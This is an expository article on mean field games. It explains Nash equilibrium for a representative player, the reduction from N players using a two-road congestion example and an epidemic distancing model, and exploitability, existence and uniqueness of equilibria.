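# Nash equilibrium in mean field games with a representative player, and why cooperation needs a different solution concept

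## What are a Nash equilibrium and a mean field game?

A mean field game is a mathematical model of decision making in a very large population. Each member is too small to affect the whole but is affected by how the whole behaves, as a commuter is delayed by a traffic jam that no single driver causes. The name comes from physics, where a mean field approximation replaces the many influences on one particle with their average. The usual solution of such a game is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. This suits a population whose members each look after themselves. A population that shares an interest, or agrees to act on one, needs a different solution, which is easy to confuse with a Nash equilibrium because the equations for the two look very similar.

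### The game with N players

Take N players. At every moment each player is in some state, such as a position in a crowd, or being healthy or infected. She picks an action, say a direction to walk in or how much to socialise. Her state, her action and chance determine her next state, and what the other players are doing may matter too. Her policy, written π, is her rule for picking actions: for each time and state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. She pays a cost at each step, and J_i stands for the total that player i expects to pay over the whole game. (Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, set up the same model with rewards to maximise. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed.)

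What player i pays depends on everybody's policies, hence the notation J_i(π_i, π_−i), where π_−i means the policies of all players except i. A list of policies (π̂_1, …, π̂_N) is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every policy π_i that she could use instead,

J_i(π̂_i, π̂_−i) ≤ J_i(π_i, π̂_−i).

π̂_−i is the same on both sides because only one player's policy changes, which is called a unilateral deviation. With the other players' policies fixed, that player faces an ordinary decision problem without strategic interaction, and a policy that solves it is a best response. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response to the others' policies. The weaker ε-Nash equilibrium adds ε to the right-hand side, so a player may gain by deviating, but by at most ε.

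The prisoner's dilemma shows that a Nash equilibrium can be worse for every player than another outcome. Two prisoners each choose to confess or stay silent. If both confess, they get three years each, and if both stay silent, they get one year each. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets five years.

Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does. If the other stays silent, confessing means zero years instead of one, and if the other confesses, it means three instead of five. So the only equilibrium is that both confess, and they serve six years in total instead of the two they would serve if both stayed silent. Guo and Laurière call mutual silence the social optimum.

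Guo and Laurière prove that the N-player game has at least one Nash equilibrium when there are finitely many states, actions and time steps, but it may have several. For example, if two players each name a fruit and each wins a point when the names match, both saying "apple" is an equilibrium, and so is both saying "banana". The definition gives no reason to expect one over the other.

### Why a large N is a problem

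The definition reads the same for two players as for two million, but for two million it is close to useless as it stands.

A general game with many players is too large even to write down. Describing a general one-shot game with n players and s strategies each requires a payoff for every player and every combination of choices, or n·sⁿ numbers in total (Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2007, *Computing Equilibria in Anonymous Games*). For a hundred players with two strategies each, this is about 10³² numbers.

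Policies in games that unfold over time have the same problem. In the N-player game above, a player's best action may depend on the current state of every other player. If a hundred people are each either healthy or infected, there are 2¹⁰⁰ joint states, roughly 10³⁰, and a policy has to cover all of them. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, objected to Nash strategies because every agent would need full information about the states and dynamics of all the others, which no pedestrian has.

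Laurière (2025), in *An Overview of Some Extensions of Mean Field Games*, notes that most games have no explicit solution and that results in complexity theory show that computing a Nash equilibrium is very hard in general. The computation is intractable even for two players, according to *Discretized Multinomial Distributions and Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* (2008), so the number of players is not the only difficulty.

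People in large populations, however, seem to manage without tracking everyone else. A household deciding how much to save takes wages and interest rates as given. Its own saving moves the interest rate a little, but the error from ignoring this is negligible when there are millions of households. A pedestrian crossing a square tries to guess where the crowd will be and ignores her own effect on it. Guo and Laurière give both examples. Mean field games are built on the hope that a player who predicts a few aggregate quantities will do nearly as well as one who tracks everybody.

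### Homogeneity and anonymity

Two assumptions make that hope precise. Laurière states them as follows.

- Homogeneity: all players have the same dynamics and the same cost function. They can be in different states at a given moment, and so do different things, but two players in the same state face the same problem.
- Anonymity: a player interacts with the others only through their empirical distribution, that is, through the share of players in each state (or in each combination of state and action). If two of the other players swap places, her cost stays the same.

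In the earlier game with a hundred players and two strategies, anonymity means that a player only needs to know how many of the other 99 chose the first strategy. There are 100 possible counts and she has two strategies, so 200 numbers describe her costs and 20,000 describe the whole game, down from 10³². If the players are also homogeneous, they all share one table of costs, so 200 numbers describe the whole game.

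Anonymity accounts for nearly all of the reduction in the size of a game's description, but it is not enough to make equilibria easy to compute. Liu (2026), in *On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation*, studies games that are anonymous but not homogeneous, such as two commuters who care only about how many others are on each route but who value their time differently. Earlier researchers had found fast algorithms for a fixed number of strategies and a moderate error, such as n^(−0.9). Liu proves that with an exponentially small error, the problem is complete for PPAD, the standard class of hard equilibrium problems, even with only two strategies. A fast method for it would therefore give a fast method for every problem in the class. With three strategies, finding an exact equilibrium is as hard as it is in games with no anonymity at all. By contrast, symmetric games, in which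 all players are identical, have polynomial-time algorithms whenever the number of strategies is fixed, as *Discretized Multinomial Distributions and Nash Equilibria in Anonymous Games* records.

Homogeneity also lets us search for one policy instead of N. Laurière observes that if all players face the same problem and their identities don't matter, one can expect an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy.

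Small individual influence is a further condition, which neither assumption implies. One player out of N can change the share of players in any state by at most 1/N, but that change may still matter a lot if costs jump at some threshold, as they do in a vote decided by one ballot. Liu therefore treats anonymity and small individual influence as separate restrictions, and allows payoff tables in which one more commuter on a route changes the payoff by its full range. Mean field theorems about finite populations usually rule out such jumps by assuming that costs vary continuously with the distribution.

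The homogeneity assumption can be loosened by dividing the agents into classes. The 2006 model of Huang and colleagues has a finite number of classes, each with its own dynamics, so only agents in the same class need to be alike. Laurière surveys several other ways to loosen both assumptions.

Under these assumptions, as the number of players N goes to infinity, the crowd becomes a probability distribution called the mean field. Any typical member can then stand for all of them as the representative player. A mean field game consists of that player's states, actions, dynamics and costs, all of which may depend on the mean field.

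### Where the theory came from

Game theorists studied infinite populations long before the term "mean field game" existed. *Equilibrium points of nonatomic games* (Schmeidler, 1973) extended Nash's existence theorem to a continuum of players, like the points on a line. Such a game is called nonatomic because no single player has any weight. Under a restriction on the payoffs, it even has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

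This early work studied games that people play once. Green later combined large games with games over time, mainly by letting the players repeat the same game, according to the literature review in *Bayesian Learning in Mean Field Games* (2024). The closest precursor of mean field games is *Anonymous Sequential Games*, by the economists Jovanovic and Rosenthal (a 1986 working paper, published in a journal in 1988). In their model, each of a continuum of agents has her own state, which changes over time, and rewards depend on how states and actions are distributed across the population (*Dynamic Population Games* (2021) summarizes the model). They proved that an equilibrium exists when the population's distribution evolves without randomness. Bergin and Bernhardt (1989), in *Anonymous Sequential Games with Aggregate Uncertainty*, extended the proof to populations whose distribution is random.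 These models already have most of the elements of a mean field game, apart from the name and the continuous-time mathematics.

Two groups working independently introduced the name and the mathematics of mean field games in the mid-2000s. The mathematicians Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions published a series of papers on the subject in 2006 and 2007. *Mean field games* (Lasry and Lions, 2007) describes a very large number of rational players with limited information, each of whom chooses her best strategy given global quantities that result from everyone's actions. Lasry and Lions took their examples from economics and finance, and derived a new type of nonlinear differential equation from them.

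Huang, Malhamé and Caines came from control engineering and had in mind problems such as power control in wireless networks. They remarked that most of the literature on large games used static models, and they wanted strategies that an agent could carry out using only local information. They named their method Nash certainty equivalence. Its central requirement is that each agent's strategy be optimal against the mass effect, and that the strategies together produce that same effect.

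### What "cooperative" means

The games so far are non-cooperative, meaning that each player minimises her own cost and takes the other players' strategies as given. The word "cooperative" is less clear, because writers use it for at least two situations.

In one of them, the players are a team, which means they all share a single cost. The members of a search party looking for a missing hiker, for example, succeed or fail together. Team members may know different things and may fail to coordinate, but none of them can gain at the others' expense.

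In the other, the players keep their own costs and agree to minimise the average,

(1/N) · (J_1 + J_2 + … + J_N).

Laurière defines a social optimum as a list of policies that minimizes this average over all possible lists, including those in which many players change policy at once. At a social optimum, a player may well be able to lower her own cost by changing her policy alone.

The prisoners illustrate the difference. Suppose they agree to stay silent because that minimises their average sentence. Each still cares about her own years in prison, and each could cut her sentence from one year to zero by confessing. Suppose instead that each prisoner cares about their total years in prison. The total is two if both stay silent, five if one confesses and six if both do, so silence is better for each of them whatever the other does. This is a different game because the prisoners' objectives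 have changed, although the possible sentences and the best outcome are the same.

The two senses therefore give the same best outcome, since minimising a total and minimising an average are the same problem. They differ when the question is whether a player would stick to her part. In *Mean Field (NCE) Stochastic Control*, Kizilkale and Caines build the distinction into the players themselves by studying populations that mix egoists with altruists, agents whose own cost function is a social one.

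Many game theorists use "cooperative game theory" to mean a third subject, the theory of coalitions and binding contracts. It deals with which groups form, what they can enforce and how they divide the gains. Research on mean field models mostly does not address these questions. Laurière describes models in which players cooperate within their group while the groups compete, but the modeller assigns players to groups at the start.

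### The two-road example

A very small game, which goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, is enough to keep these ideas apart. A unit mass of drivers wants to get from the same starting point to the same destination. "Unit mass" means that the whole population counts as 1, any group of drivers counts as a fraction, and a single driver counts as zero. There are two roads:

- Road A is long and wide. It always costs 1, say one hour.
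- Road B is short and narrow. It costs x, where x is the share of drivers on it. If a quarter of them take it, the trip lasts fifteen minutes, and if all of them do, it lasts an hour.

The game has one step, and every driver is in the same state, so states play no part. The action is A or B. A policy is a probability p of taking road B, and the mean field is the share x. A driver who uses policy p while a share x of the population is on road B expects to pay

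J(p; x) = (1 − p)·1 + p·x.

The game is homogeneous, because this formula is the same for every driver, and anonymous, because the other drivers enter it only through x. It has no thresholds, because the travel time on road B rises smoothly with traffic. If there were a hundred drivers, one who moved from A to B would raise x by 0.01 and lengthen everyone's trip on B by about half a minute. With a unit mass of drivers, her choice of p has no effect on x, even though x is made up entirely of choices like hers.

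## How does a game among many players become one player's problem?

In the two-road game, going from a hundred drivers to a unit mass took one sentence, because the game has a single step and nobody's state changes. It takes more work when states change over time and chance plays a part, as in an epidemic. Cui and Koeppl (2021), in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a very small model of one, which Guo and Laurière also use. Every player is either susceptible (healthy, but able to catch the disease) or infected. At each step she either socialises or distances, with these consequences:

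- A susceptible player who socialises catches the disease with probability 0.81 times the share of the population that is infected. If she distances, she cannot catch it.
- An infected player recovers with probability 0.3, whatever she does. She can then catch the disease again.
- A step costs her 1 if she is infected, plus 0.5 if she distances.

At the start 60% of the population is infected, and time runs from 0 to 50.

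### The weight of one player

Write μ_t^N for the empirical distribution of the N players' states at time t. By anonymity, it is the only thing about the others that matters to player i. Her expected cost is therefore

J_i(π_i, π_−i) = E[ c(s_0, a_0, μ_0^N) + c(s_1, a_1, μ_1^N) + … + c(s_T, a_T, μ_T^N) ],

where s_t and a_t are her own state and action at time t, and c is the cost of one step. Her next state may depend on μ_t^N too. (In the epidemic, that is the only place where the distribution comes in. In other models, including the two roads, the distribution of actions matters as well.)

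Player i is herself one of the N players whom the distribution counts. Separating her from the rest gives

μ_t^N = (1/N) · (her own state) + (1 − 1/N) · (the distribution among the other N − 1 players).

So if she goes from susceptible to infected, the infected share rises by 1/N. With a hundred players, this adds 0.0081 to the risk of each susceptible player who socialises, and with a million players it adds less than one in a million.

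She also has an indirect influence, because the people she infects go on to infect others. If 40% of the population is susceptible and socialising, one extra infected player causes an average of 0.81 × 0.4 = 0.324 extra infections at the next step, whatever the population size N. But her own future risk depends on the infected share, which those extra infections change by only 0.324/N. Over a fixed number of steps, the indirect effects on that share stay of order 1/N, so for a large enough N she can ignore them when choosing her best policy.

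### Propagation of chaos

The distribution among the other players is still random, since it depends on who recovers and who falls ill. At time 0 this randomness is easy to handle. If each player is independently infected with probability 0.6, then by the law of large numbers, the infected share is close to 60% with many players. The difference is typically about 5 percentage points with a hundred players and 0.05 points with a million.

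After that, the players are no longer independent. If a population of a hundred happens to start with 65 infected, everyone who socialises runs a higher risk than expected, so their outcomes are correlated. A family of results called propagation of chaos shows that such correlations fade as N grows. "Chaos" here means independence, and it propagates because players who start out independent stay nearly independent.

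The argument goes one step at a time, for players who all use the same policy and look only at their own state:

1. Suppose that the distribution at time t is close to some known μ_t.
2. Given everybody's current state and action, the players' next states are independent of each other. The law of large numbers therefore applies to this one step, and the new distribution is close to its expected value.
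3. If the transition probabilities vary smoothly with the distribution, the small error at time t causes only a small error in that expected value.
4. Repeating this T times keeps the whole path close to a deterministic one, with an error that vanishes as N goes to infinity.

For example, if everybody in the epidemic always socialises, the limiting path satisfies

μ_{t+1}(infected) = 0.7 · μ_t(infected) + 0.81 · μ_t(infected) · μ_t(susceptible).

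The infected share rises from 60% to 61.4%, then to 62.2%, and levels off at 63%. Individuals keep falling ill and recovering at random, but the share who are ill hardly changes.

*Quantitative mean-field limit for interacting branching diffusions* (2021) notes that when the members of a population are interchangeable, they become independent in the limit exactly when the empirical distribution converges to a deterministic one. Roughly, two players' fates were linked only through the random share of infected people, so the link disappears once that share stops being random. The empirical distribution is also easier to study than the joint distribution of all the players. *Derivation of wealth distributions from biased exchange of money* (2021) points out that the empirical distribution remains a distribution over the same set of states however large N gets, whereas the joint distribution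 grows with every player added.

For games with finitely many states, *Mean-Field Games Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) proves that the empirical distribution concentrates around its mean field limit. *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games* (2026) proves convergence in continuous time, both when players keep a fixed policy and when their policies evolve. Neither result establishes what optimising players will do. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024) caution in *Learning in Mean Field Games* that players are more complicated than particles because they react to each other's decisions, and the policies they choose may change with N.

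### One player against a fixed path

Once the path is deterministic, a player learns nothing by watching the crowd, because she can compute the path in advance from the policy that everyone uses. Cui and Koeppl therefore call the mean field "non-informative". Her policy can then be decentralised, meaning it depends only on the time and her own state.

The reduction now takes the path μ = (μ_0, μ_1, …, μ_T) as given and holds it fixed, whatever she does. What remains is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision maker whose actions affect both her costs and the probabilities of her next state. Her expected cost is

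J(π; μ) = E[ c(s_0, a_0, μ_0) + c(s_1, a_1, μ_1) + … + c(s_T, a_T, μ_T) ],

where her policy π picks the actions and each next state has the probabilities P(· | s_t, a_t, μ_t). The formula is nearly the same as the one for player i. The difference is that μ_t is now a list of known numbers, so the other players' policies have disappeared from the problem.

A player in the N-player game also faces a Markov decision process once the other players fix their policies. But the state of that process has to include everybody's state, so a hundred people give 2¹⁰⁰ joint states. In the reduced problem, the player has two possible states at each of 51 times, so 102 probabilities of distancing describe any policy she could use.

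Guo and Laurière measured how much time this saves on a small road network. With 50 drivers, twenty updates took about 120 seconds with an algorithm for the finite game and about 0.076 seconds with one for the mean field game. The finite game's running time rises steeply with the number of drivers, while the mean field game's stays roughly flat. Because they matched the number of updates and not the accuracy of the answers, the ratio of about 1,600 is not a fair measure of the speed-up. The roughly flat running time is more informative, since one would expect it when N no longer appears in the problem.

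The reduction also avoids a mathematical difficulty in the older nonatomic games. Laurière and colleagues note that it is hard to define independent randomness rigorously for each member of a continuum of players. A mean field game needs only one player and a distribution, so nobody has to construct the continuum.

### Two distributions

The distribution of the population, μ_t, is easy to confuse with the distribution of the representative player's own state, m_t. In the epidemic, μ_t(infected) is the share of people who are ill at time t, and m_t(infected) is the probability that the representative player is ill at that time.

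Lambrecht and Laurière (2026), in *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise*, write a separate recursion for each. Without the common noise, and with π for the population's policy and π′ for hers, these are

μ_{t+1}(s′) = Σ μ_t(s) · π_t(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a, μ_t),

m_{t+1}(s′) = Σ m_t(s) · π′_t(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a, μ_t),

where both sums run over all states s and actions a. In the second line, m_t gives the odds of where she is now, but P still contains μ_t, because what she catches depends on how many other people are ill.

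Suppose everyone else socialises and she alone always distances. The infected share of the population climbs from 60% towards 63%. Her own probability of being infected shrinks by a factor of 0.7 at each step, from 60% to 42% to 29%, and after ten steps it is below 2%. If she socialises like everybody else, the two recursions become identical and so do the numbers. They generally come apart as soon as she does anything else. (There are harmless exceptions. For example, distancing while infected costs her something but leaves her chances of recovery unchanged.)

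In the two-road game, this is the distinction between one driver's p and the population's x. Laurière and colleagues use different symbols for individual and population behaviour even in games like this one, where both are just distributions over actions.

### When is distancing worth it?

With a given path of infection rates, the epidemic becomes a problem that one can solve by hand, working backwards from the last step. Let V_t(s) be the lowest expected cost from time t onwards for a player in state s, and let

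Δ_t = V_t(infected) − V_t(susceptible)

be the extra cost of being infected at time t.

An infected player should always socialise. Distancing would cost her 0.5, and it would neither speed up her recovery nor change the path. (It would not protect anyone else either. In this model the risk of infection depends on how many people are infected, whatever those people are doing.)

A susceptible player has a real choice. Distancing costs 0.5 for certain. Socialising costs nothing now, but with probability 0.81 · μ_t(infected) she starts the next step infected, which costs her an extra Δ_{t+1}. So distancing is better when

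0.81 · μ_t(infected) · Δ_{t+1} > 0.5.

To find Δ, compare the two states. An infected player pays 1 now and is still infected at the next step with probability 0.7. A susceptible player pays for whichever of her two options is cheaper. This gives

Δ_t = 1 + 0.7 · Δ_{t+1} − min{ 0.5, 0.81 · μ_t(infected) · Δ_{t+1} },

starting from Δ_51 = 0, since nothing happens after time 50.

On a path where 60% of the population is infected throughout, the expected loss from socialising is 0.486 · Δ_{t+1}.

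| Time t | Extra cost of being infected at the next step | Expected loss from socialising | Better choice if susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0 | socialise |
| 49 | 1 | 0.486 | socialise |
| 48 | 1.214 | 0.590 | distance |
| 47 | 1.350 | 0.656 | distance |
| 0 | 1.667 | 0.810 | distance |

Up to time 48, she distances whenever she is healthy. She goes out for the last two steps, when too little time is left for an infection to harm her much.

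Far from the end, Δ settles at 1.667. An infection lasts 1/0.3 = 3.33 steps on average and costs 1 per step, but it also spares her the distancing cost of 0.5 per step. With this value of Δ, distancing is worthwhile if the constant infection rate is above 0.5 / (0.81 × 1.667), or about 37%. In general, with infection coefficient β, recovery probability r and distancing cost w, where w is less than 1, the threshold is w·r / (β·(1 − w)). A higher distancing cost or faster recovery raises the threshold.

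The 37% threshold holds only if the infection rate stays constant. Suppose that 20% of people are infected today. If the rate will stay at 20%, a healthy player should socialise. If she knows that the disease will vanish tomorrow, with plenty of time left, she should distance today, because being healthy is worth more when she can go out without risk from tomorrow. Δ_{t+1} rises to 3.33, so the expected loss from socialising is 0.81 × 0.2 × 3.33 = 0.54. If the disease persists, avoiding it today gains her less, since she may well catch it later anyway. The representative player therefore needs to know the crowd's whole path, not just its current state.

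Nothing so far guarantees that the path she assumes will happen. If everybody distanced because they expected the infected share to stay at 60%, it would fall to 42% at the next step. A mean field Nash equilibrium must also satisfy the consistency condition, which rules out such mistakes. When Cui and Koeppl computed an approximate equilibrium of this game, the infected share fell until distancing and risking infection were equally good, and people stopped distancing at the very end. By the calculation above, that share should be near 37% while the end is still far off.

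### Neither the average person nor the economists' representative agent

Laurière and colleagues describe the representative player as someone sampled from the population's distribution. At time 0, she is infected with probability 0.6 and healthy otherwise, and she acts differently in the two cases. The word "representative" can misleadingly suggest an average member of the population, but that person would be 60% infected, and nobody is. When everyone uses her policy, her expected cost equals the population's cost averaged over people in different situations.

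Economists have used a similar term, "representative individual", for something else. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, describes macroeconomic models that treat the choices of all consumers as those of one individual, who maximises her own utility and whose choices coincide with the aggregate choices. Kirman thought that the representative individual "deserves a decent burial". One of his objections is that even if every consumer maximises utility, the group may choose x over y on one occasion and y over x on another, with both available each time, so the combined choices need not look like those of any sensible individual. Another is that the representative's preferences can mislead even when her choices match the aggregate. Kirman cites a numerical example by Jerison in which the representative individual prefers situation a to situation b,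 while both of the consumers she represents prefer b to a.

These objections mostly don't apply to the representative player of a mean field game. The model keeps the whole distribution of people across states and adds up what they do to get aggregate behaviour, so it doesn't assume that the total behaves like a person. The economic models that dropped the single representative consumer are mean field games. Moll (2019), in *Mean Field Games in Macroeconomics*, counts "heterogeneous agent models" as an important class of them and lists questions they address, such as why income and wealth are so unequally distributed. Economists could not study that question using a model with one average household. Kirman's complaint does apply in part to the assumption that players are homogeneous, though modellers can relax that assumption by making a permanent trait, such as age or patience, part of a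 player's state.

The more important difference for cooperation is that the representative player cannot change the aggregate by changing her own choice. If she decides to distance in the epidemic, the infected share of the population follows the same path as before. If her choice were by definition the aggregate choice, the same decision would lower the infected share from 60% to 42%.

### What the reduction leaves out

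The reduction ignores each player's influence on the population. This is accurate for her own cost, but her total effect on everyone else does not vanish as the population grows. The infected player who causes a third of a case on average does so in a population of any size. She adds a cost of order 1/N to each of N people, so the total is of order 1. J(π; μ) omits this total because a selfish player has no reason to count it.

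The reduction to one player also removes the other players' identities. The representative player interacts only with a distribution, so she cannot avoid one particular sick relative, follow a leader or punish someone who broke a promise. Some of the extensions that Laurière surveys restore some of this. In major-minor games, one player is large enough for her actions alone to affect the population. In graphon games, players sit in a very large network, and a player's position determines how strongly each part of the population affects her.

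The basic version also has no common noise, meaning shocks that hit everyone at once, such as a new virus variant that makes every contact riskier. Averaging over many players removes the effect of shocks that hit them independently, but not of common ones. With common noise, propagation of chaos holds only conditionally, as in *Quantitative relative entropy estimates for interacting particle systems with common noise* (2024). Given the common shocks, the players become independent and their distribution converges, but the limit depends on those shocks and so is itself random.

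The player then has reason to watch the crowd again, because its behaviour gives her information about the shocks. Lambrecht and Laurière tested this by having learners imitate expert players in three simulated games with common noise. Policies that ignored the population's distribution failed to capture the equilibrium behaviour. A modeller can still reduce such a game to one player's problem, but the player's policy must take the current distribution as an input. In the epidemic, she would have to plan for every infection rate that might arise, so the table of 102 probabilities would no longer be enough.

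## How is Nash equilibrium defined for a representative player?

The reduction to one player takes the population's path μ as given, so something else has to determine that path. In an equilibrium, μ must be the path that the players themselves produce. A mean field Nash equilibrium is a pair (π̂, μ̂) of a policy and a mean field that satisfies two conditions:

1. Best response: J(π̂; μ̂) ≤ J(π; μ̂) for every policy π.
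2. Consistency: μ̂ = μ^π̂, the mean field that arises when everyone uses π̂.

*Learning controls in mean field games* (Meynard, 2026) describes such an equilibrium as an expectation that comes true. If all players expect the population to follow μ̂ and choose their best policies on that basis, the population does follow μ̂.

Neither condition is enough on its own. In the epidemic, distancing is a best response to an assumed constant infection rate of 60%, but the rate would not stay at 60% if everybody distanced. If everybody always socialises, the infection path is consistent with that behaviour, but a healthy player would do better to distance.

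Substituting the second condition into the first gives a single inequality. A policy π is a mean field Nash equilibrium if

J(π; μ^π) ≤ J(π′; μ^π) for every policy π′.

Laurière states the definition in both forms and notes that they are equivalent.

### Why the population stays put

On the right-hand side of the inequality, the player uses π′ but the population still follows μ^π. Suppose every driver in the two-road game takes road B with probability 3/4. Then x = 3/4, and the average trip lasts 0.8125 hours, or just under 49 minutes. A driver who switches to always taking B cuts her expected trip to 45 minutes, so p = 3/4 is not an equilibrium. If all the drivers switched with her, each would need an hour, but the inequality only considers a change by one driver.

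The path μ^π stays the same because all the other players keep using π and the deviating player has no weight. As Makkar, Unger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations*, the only game-theoretic element is the requirement that the population's policy be optimal against the path it generates.

The definition is non-cooperative only because μ^π stays fixed when the representative player deviates to π′. If the right-hand side were J(π′; μ^π′), the inequality would compare two policies for the entire population, and π would have to minimise J(π; μ^π), which is the cooperative objective.

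### The equilibrium of the two-road game

In the two-road game, consistency means x = p. Laurière and colleagues interpret this condition to mean that all agents are rational in the same way and therefore behave alike.

Suppose x is less than 1. Road B costs x and road A costs 1, so the only best response is p = 1. Consistency would then require x = 1, a contradiction. If x = 1, both roads cost 1, so no driver can gain by moving to A, and p = 1 is a best response. In the only equilibrium, all drivers take road B and each has a cost of 1.

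When x = 1, drivers are indifferent between the two roads, so any value of p is a best response, including p = 0.3. But if everybody used p = 0.3, x would be 0.3 and road B would be much faster than road A. Of these best responses, only p = 1 satisfies the consistency condition.

### A fixed point

Write BR(μ) for the set of all best responses to μ. Starting from a policy π, one can work out the mean field μ^π that it produces and then the set BR(μ^π) of best responses to that mean field. The policy is an equilibrium if this loop can lead back to it:

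π ∈ BR(μ^π).

Mathematicians call such a π a fixed point of the combined map.

In one of the earliest examples in the field, the loop involves a single number, the start time of a meeting. *An Introduction to Mean Field Games using probabilistic methods* (Vasiliadis, 2019) describes a meeting of professors that starts only when 75% of them have arrived. Each professor chooses a target arrival time, but random delays shift her actual arrival. She incurs penalties for arriving after the scheduled time, for arriving after the actual start, and for waiting for the meeting to begin. If the meeting is scheduled for 10:00 and everyone expects it to start at 10:10, they choose the best targets for a 10:10 start. Those targets and the delays determine when 75% have arrived. The expectation is an equilibrium if that happens at 10:10, but not if it happens at 10:14.

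### Exploitability

For a policy that is not an equilibrium, one can measure how far it falls short. Its exploitability is the most that one player could save by deviating while everyone else keeps using it:

Expl(π) = J(π; μ^π) − min J(π′; μ^π),

where the minimum runs over all policies π′. It is never negative, because she could always choose π′ = π, and it is zero exactly when π is a mean field Nash equilibrium. Guo and Laurière call a policy with exploitability of at most ε an ε-mean field Nash equilibrium. Makkar and colleagues use the name "Nash gap" for the same quantity.

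In the two-road game, a driver who uses p like everyone else pays (1 − p) + p², and the cheapest road costs p. The difference is

Expl(p) = (1 − p)².

This is 0.5625 at p = 1/4, 0.0625 at p = 3/4, and zero only at p = 1.

In *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games* (2020), Perrin, Perolat and colleagues generalised exploitability to mean field games and argued for using it to test numerical solutions. Researchers had usually measured distances between distributions or between value functions. A few had used a version of exploitability that covered every possible starting state at every time, which gave much weight to states that players almost never reach. Perrin and colleagues average over the states where players actually start.

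They also warn that the absolute value means little, since it scales with the units of the rewards. Measuring the two-road costs in minutes instead of hours multiplies every exploitability by 60. A low value doesn't guarantee that behaviour is close to equilibrium. At p = 0.9, a tenth of the drivers are still on road A, but a driver can save only 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds, by deviating. Exploitability also doesn't measure how well off people are. As p rises from 3/4 to 1, exploitability falls to zero while the average trip gets longer.

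### Randomising or splitting up

A policy such as p = 3/4 can mean that each driver randomises, taking road B with probability 3/4, or that three quarters of the drivers always take B and the rest always take A. The mean field is the same in both cases. J(p; p) is one driver's expected cost in the first case and the average cost across drivers in the second.

In an equilibrium where players use several actions, those actions must be equally good, because otherwise some players would gain by switching to a better one. It therefore makes no difference to anyone who takes which action.

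The epidemic has an equilibrium of this kind while the end is still far off. At an infected share of about 37%, a healthy player is indifferent between distancing and socialising. The share stays at 37% only if new infections balance recoveries. If a fraction q of healthy people socialise, this requires

0.81 × 0.37 × 0.63 × q = 0.3 × 0.37,

so q is about 0.59. Each healthy person may socialise with probability 0.59 at every step, or 59% of those who are healthy at that step may socialise while the others stay in.

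With several time steps, a single policy can reproduce the mean field of a permanently split population if it weights each group's action probabilities by how many of its members are in the state concerned, which is the rule Perrin and colleagues use. Suppose that half the population always socialises and the other half distances whenever healthy. The cautious half soon stops being ill, and the infected share of the whole population settles at about 13%, all of them socialisers. The healthy 87% then consists of the cautious 50% and another 37% who socialise. Under the single policy that reproduces this mean field, a healthy person therefore distances with probability 50/87, or 57%, not 1/2.

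### Existence

Guo and Laurière prove that a mean field Nash equilibrium exists if there are finitely many states, actions and time steps, and if the costs and transition probabilities vary continuously with the mean field. They use a theorem by Kakutani about maps that assign a set of points to each point, as BR does. Such a map has a fixed point if it satisfies a few conditions, which they check as follows:

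- The policies form a closed, bounded set with no holes or dents (a compact convex set), because a policy is a list of probabilities.
- There is always at least one best response, since the player has finitely many actions to compare at each step.
- If two actions are equally good in some state, so is any mixture of them. The set of best responses is therefore convex too.
- A small change in the policy that everyone uses changes the mean field only slightly, and hence also the value of each action. So if a sequence of policies converges and their best responses converge too, the limit of the best responses is a best response to the limit policy.

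The convexity step can fail because a policy can minimise a player's expected cost and still prescribe bad actions in states that it never reaches. Mixing two such policies could take her into those states, where the bad actions would raise her expected cost. Guo and Laurière avoid this by considering only policies that are optimal from every state at every time.

For a game with two actions, Kakutani's theorem can be shown on a graph with the population's share x on the horizontal axis and the best responses p on the vertical axis. The theorem's conditions make the best responses form an unbroken curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge, so the curve has to meet the diagonal p = x. In the two-road game, the curve runs along the top of the square, meets the diagonal at the top right corner, and drops straight down at x = 1.

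Without continuity, there may be no equilibrium. Suppose that road B costs 0 if the fraction x of drivers who use it is at most 1/2, and costs 2 otherwise, while road A still costs 1. If x is at most 1/2, everybody prefers B, so x would have to be 1. If x is greater than 1/2, everybody prefers A, so x would have to be 0, and therefore no value of x is consistent.

Randomised policies matter as well, because without them the set of policies is not convex. Vasiliadis illustrates this with matching pennies, a game in which two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so no pair of definite choices is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads with probability 1/2.

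One can also look for the fixed point among summaries of the mean field. Makkar and colleagues do this for games in which costs and transitions depend on the population only through a few aggregate numbers. Their routing example has 400 combinations of trip and route but only 56 road segments. A driver's travel time depends on the traffic on those segments, so she needs to know only 56 numbers about the population.

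### Uniqueness

Kakutani's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, and there may be several. Two kinds of condition rule that out.

One is contraction. Suppose that every mean field has a single best response, and that going once round the loop always brings two different mean fields closer together by at least a fixed factor. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeating the loop from any starting point then leads to the same fixed point. Guo and Laurière prove this when the product of two bounds is less than 1, one on how strongly the mean field reacts to the policy and the other on how strongly the best response reacts to the mean field.

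This is a severe restriction in games with finitely many states and actions. Such a game always has a best response without randomisation, so if the best response is unique, it must be a deterministic policy. Deterministic policies are isolated, and a best response that varies continuously cannot jump from one to another, so it must be the same policy for every mean field. An example is the mean field prisoner's dilemma described by Laurière and colleagues, where defecting gives a reward exactly 1 higher than cooperating, however many others cooperate.

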